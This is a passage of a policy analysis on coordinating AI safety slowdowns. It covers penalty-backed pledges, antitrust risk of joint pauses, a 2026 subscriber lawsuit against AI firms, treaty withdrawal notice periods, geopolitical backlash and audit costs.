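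Their alternative lets teams choose between acting independently and making a binding agreement to act safely. The other team or an institution punishes only teams that sign and then break the agreement. This produced good results for the group across the whole range of short races they studied. The threat of punishment made safety promises credible when speed was dangerous, while teams could still move fast when it was harmless.

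The result supports adding penalties to pledges like the White House Accord, which has none. But the model behind it, like the earlier one, leaves out harm to the public, and penalties require someone to detect cheating. A real holdout may also refuse the agreement altogether if racing is profitable enough, a problem that a law avoids.

### Why companies may be unable to agree among themselves

A court may see an agreement to slow down as a cartel. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids agreements between competitors in restraint of trade. Courts judge most agreements by weighing the benefits to competition against the harm, but they usually treat agreements to limit output as illegal "per se", without weighing the benefits. Felstead applies these rules to four versions of a coordinated pause that Alaga and Schuett described in 2023.

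| Version | How the pause happens | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Each developer decides alone, perhaps under public pressure | Little |
| Joint contract | Developers agree to pause if anyone's model fails safety tests | Considerable; a court might condemn it per se |
| Shared auditor | Each signs separately with one auditor, and pauses if another's model fails | Still present, though objective tests would help the developers' case |
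| Legal requirement | A law orders the pause | None |

Short of a law, the version that would most reassure a developer about its rivals is therefore also the riskiest. Even an old promise by OpenAI could create legal problems. Its charter commits the company to stop competing with, and start assisting, a safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI first. Felstead thinks the promise to stop competing might be lawful on its own, but that working out the details with the other company could make it an illegal agreement.

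On 18 September 2026, four subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (Musk's company, also called xAI), claiming that the companies had illegally agreed to slow AI development and so reduced the value of paid subscriptions. They want to represent subscribers across the country. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reported that the complaint relies mainly on the events of 12 September, when the heads of OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI publicly welcomed Amodei's essay. It also cites a July statement in which senior employees of several companies described competitive pressure not to slow down alone.

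The plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down by itself. They object to "collective restraint", and they have yet to prove that anyone agreed to it. Even so, the suit shows that conditional promises can carry a legal risk. In an assurance game, a public reply to a rival's pledge builds confidence, but the plaintiffs are using one as evidence of a conspiracy.

Amodei had anticipated the difficulty and asked the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" even if it did not take part in them. Sam Altman replied that companies did not have to wait for an exemption to begin, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). His policy chief, Chris Lehane, said OpenAI had been working on safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks and saw no need for a waiver.

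Both men could be right, since they may be thinking of different conversations. Two senators, Jim Banks and Adam Schiff, have proposed an antitrust exemption for sharing information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese attempts to steal from American companies (NDTV Profit, *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety*). Gold reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (2026) that senators had tried to attach such an exemption to the annual defence bill. An exemption with that scope would make it safer to warn a competitor about a dangerous flaw, but it would not clearly let competitors agree to delay their models.

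Officials doubt that companies need an antitrust exemption. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning that large companies would use it to keep out challengers. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, said existing law left room for safety work and offered to meet any company with a concern. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* describes a possible model, the two agencies' 2014 guidance that competitors could generally share technical information about cyberattacks. It adds that the guidance doesn't settle whether competitors may coordinate on release dates or the pace of development.

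Companies have had less guidance than usual in the meantime. The agencies withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024 and had not replaced them as of 2026, according to AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel*. Even new guidelines would not bind private plaintiffs such as the four subscribers. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* concludes that existing legal protections for joint research only partly cover agreements to slow down together, and that companies may need the government's involvement or a new law. An act of Congress would therefore be the safest legal basis for a joint slowdown.

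### What notice periods and penalties have achieved

Treaties often let members leave after giving notice. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires three months' notice and an explanation of the "extraordinary events" behind the decision. North Korea gave notice in March 1993, after international inspectors found discrepancies in its account of its plutonium and asked to inspect further. The United States opened talks, and North Korea suspended its withdrawal one day before it would have taken effect. The following year, it agreed to freeze its plutonium programme in return for fuel and new reactors.

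The deal collapsed in 2002. In January 2003 North Korea announced that it was leaving immediately, arguing that it had only one day left in its old notice period. It tested a nuclear weapon in October 2006, and the UN Security Council imposed sanctions within a week. The sanctions have since grown much harsher, but North Korea still has its weapons.

When North Korea announced in 1993 that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the required notice period gave diplomats three months to make an offer, which led to a nuclear freeze of about eight years. The penalties came after North Korea had already obtained the nuclear weapons it had left the treaty to build. They may have discouraged other countries from leaving, but that is hard to show.

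In December 2001, President George W. Bush gave the six months' notice required to leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which had limited missile defences since 1972. He did not change his mind during those six months, and the United States faced no penalty for leaving. Russia called the decision a mistake and abandoned a separate arms treaty the day after the withdrawal took effect, though that treaty had never come into force. But the notice period gave the two governments time to negotiate, and they signed new limits on nuclear warheads in May 2002.

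Longer delays can outlast a government. President Trump announced in June 2017 that the United States would leave the Paris climate agreement, but the agreement's rules delayed the withdrawal until November 2020, a day after he lost the election. His successor rejoined within four months. When Trump gave notice again in January 2025, at the start of his new term, the rules delayed the withdrawal by only a year.

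Some governments might join a treaty because leaving it would be awkward for political opponents who later take office. Harstad and Kessler (2024), in *Present Bias in Politics and Self–Committing Treaties*, model governments that want future policy to be sustainable but are tempted to put off the sacrifices while in office. In their model, this leads more countries to sign, especially where politics is unstable and polarised. The United States seems to fit that description, since its position on AI changed with its president. But the effect is weaker when more of the benefits spill over to other countries, and with AI a large share of them would.

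These exits are an imperfect guide to AI because North Korea needed more than three and a half years to test a bomb after leaving, whereas an AI developer could already have a dangerous model on the day it gave notice. Six months' notice is also longer than the lead many developers have over their rivals. A notice period would help more if the party leaving had to keep accepting inspections and could not release anything it trained in the meantime. Most company pledges have no exit procedure, so a developer can stop complying without giving the others time to respond.

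### When pressure backfires

A government under pressure may see a safety club as an alliance against it. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, quotes China's Global Times, which called Amodei's essay an attempt "to curb China's AI development through technological barriers and regulatory monopolies". Amodei's plan combines an offer of cooperation with tighter chip controls, so the suspicion has some basis, though a state newspaper has its own reasons for voicing it.

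In the worked example, the danger comes from hostility between the two blocs, and having two would not be a problem if both took the same precautions. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, greater enmity leads the leader to take fewer precautions, even if neither side's abilities change. A club that persuaded a few undecided states to join could therefore still raise the total risk if it convinced its main rival that losing would be intolerable. The club would be harder to mistake for a blockade if it published its entry conditions in advance and China could meet them.

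The domestic version of this objection is that safety rules protect the companies that help write them. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial pressure makes AI more dangerous, but points out that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow. He does not think the industry should police itself. According to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*, some smaller technology companies have also questioned whether a waiver would strengthen the largest ones. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* compares the risk to drug companies designing an approval process so expensive that generic drugs never reach the market.

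The worry about cost is sound. A $20 million audit would take 0.1% of a company's annual revenue if it earns $20 billion, but 40% if it earns $50 million. Lawmakers can spare most small companies this cost by basing duties on what a model can do, as the FRONTIER Act would. They can't safely exempt a small company that trains a dangerous model, because it could then legally avoid the safety rules. A government could instead pay for that company's tests, which would lower its costs without weakening the rules.
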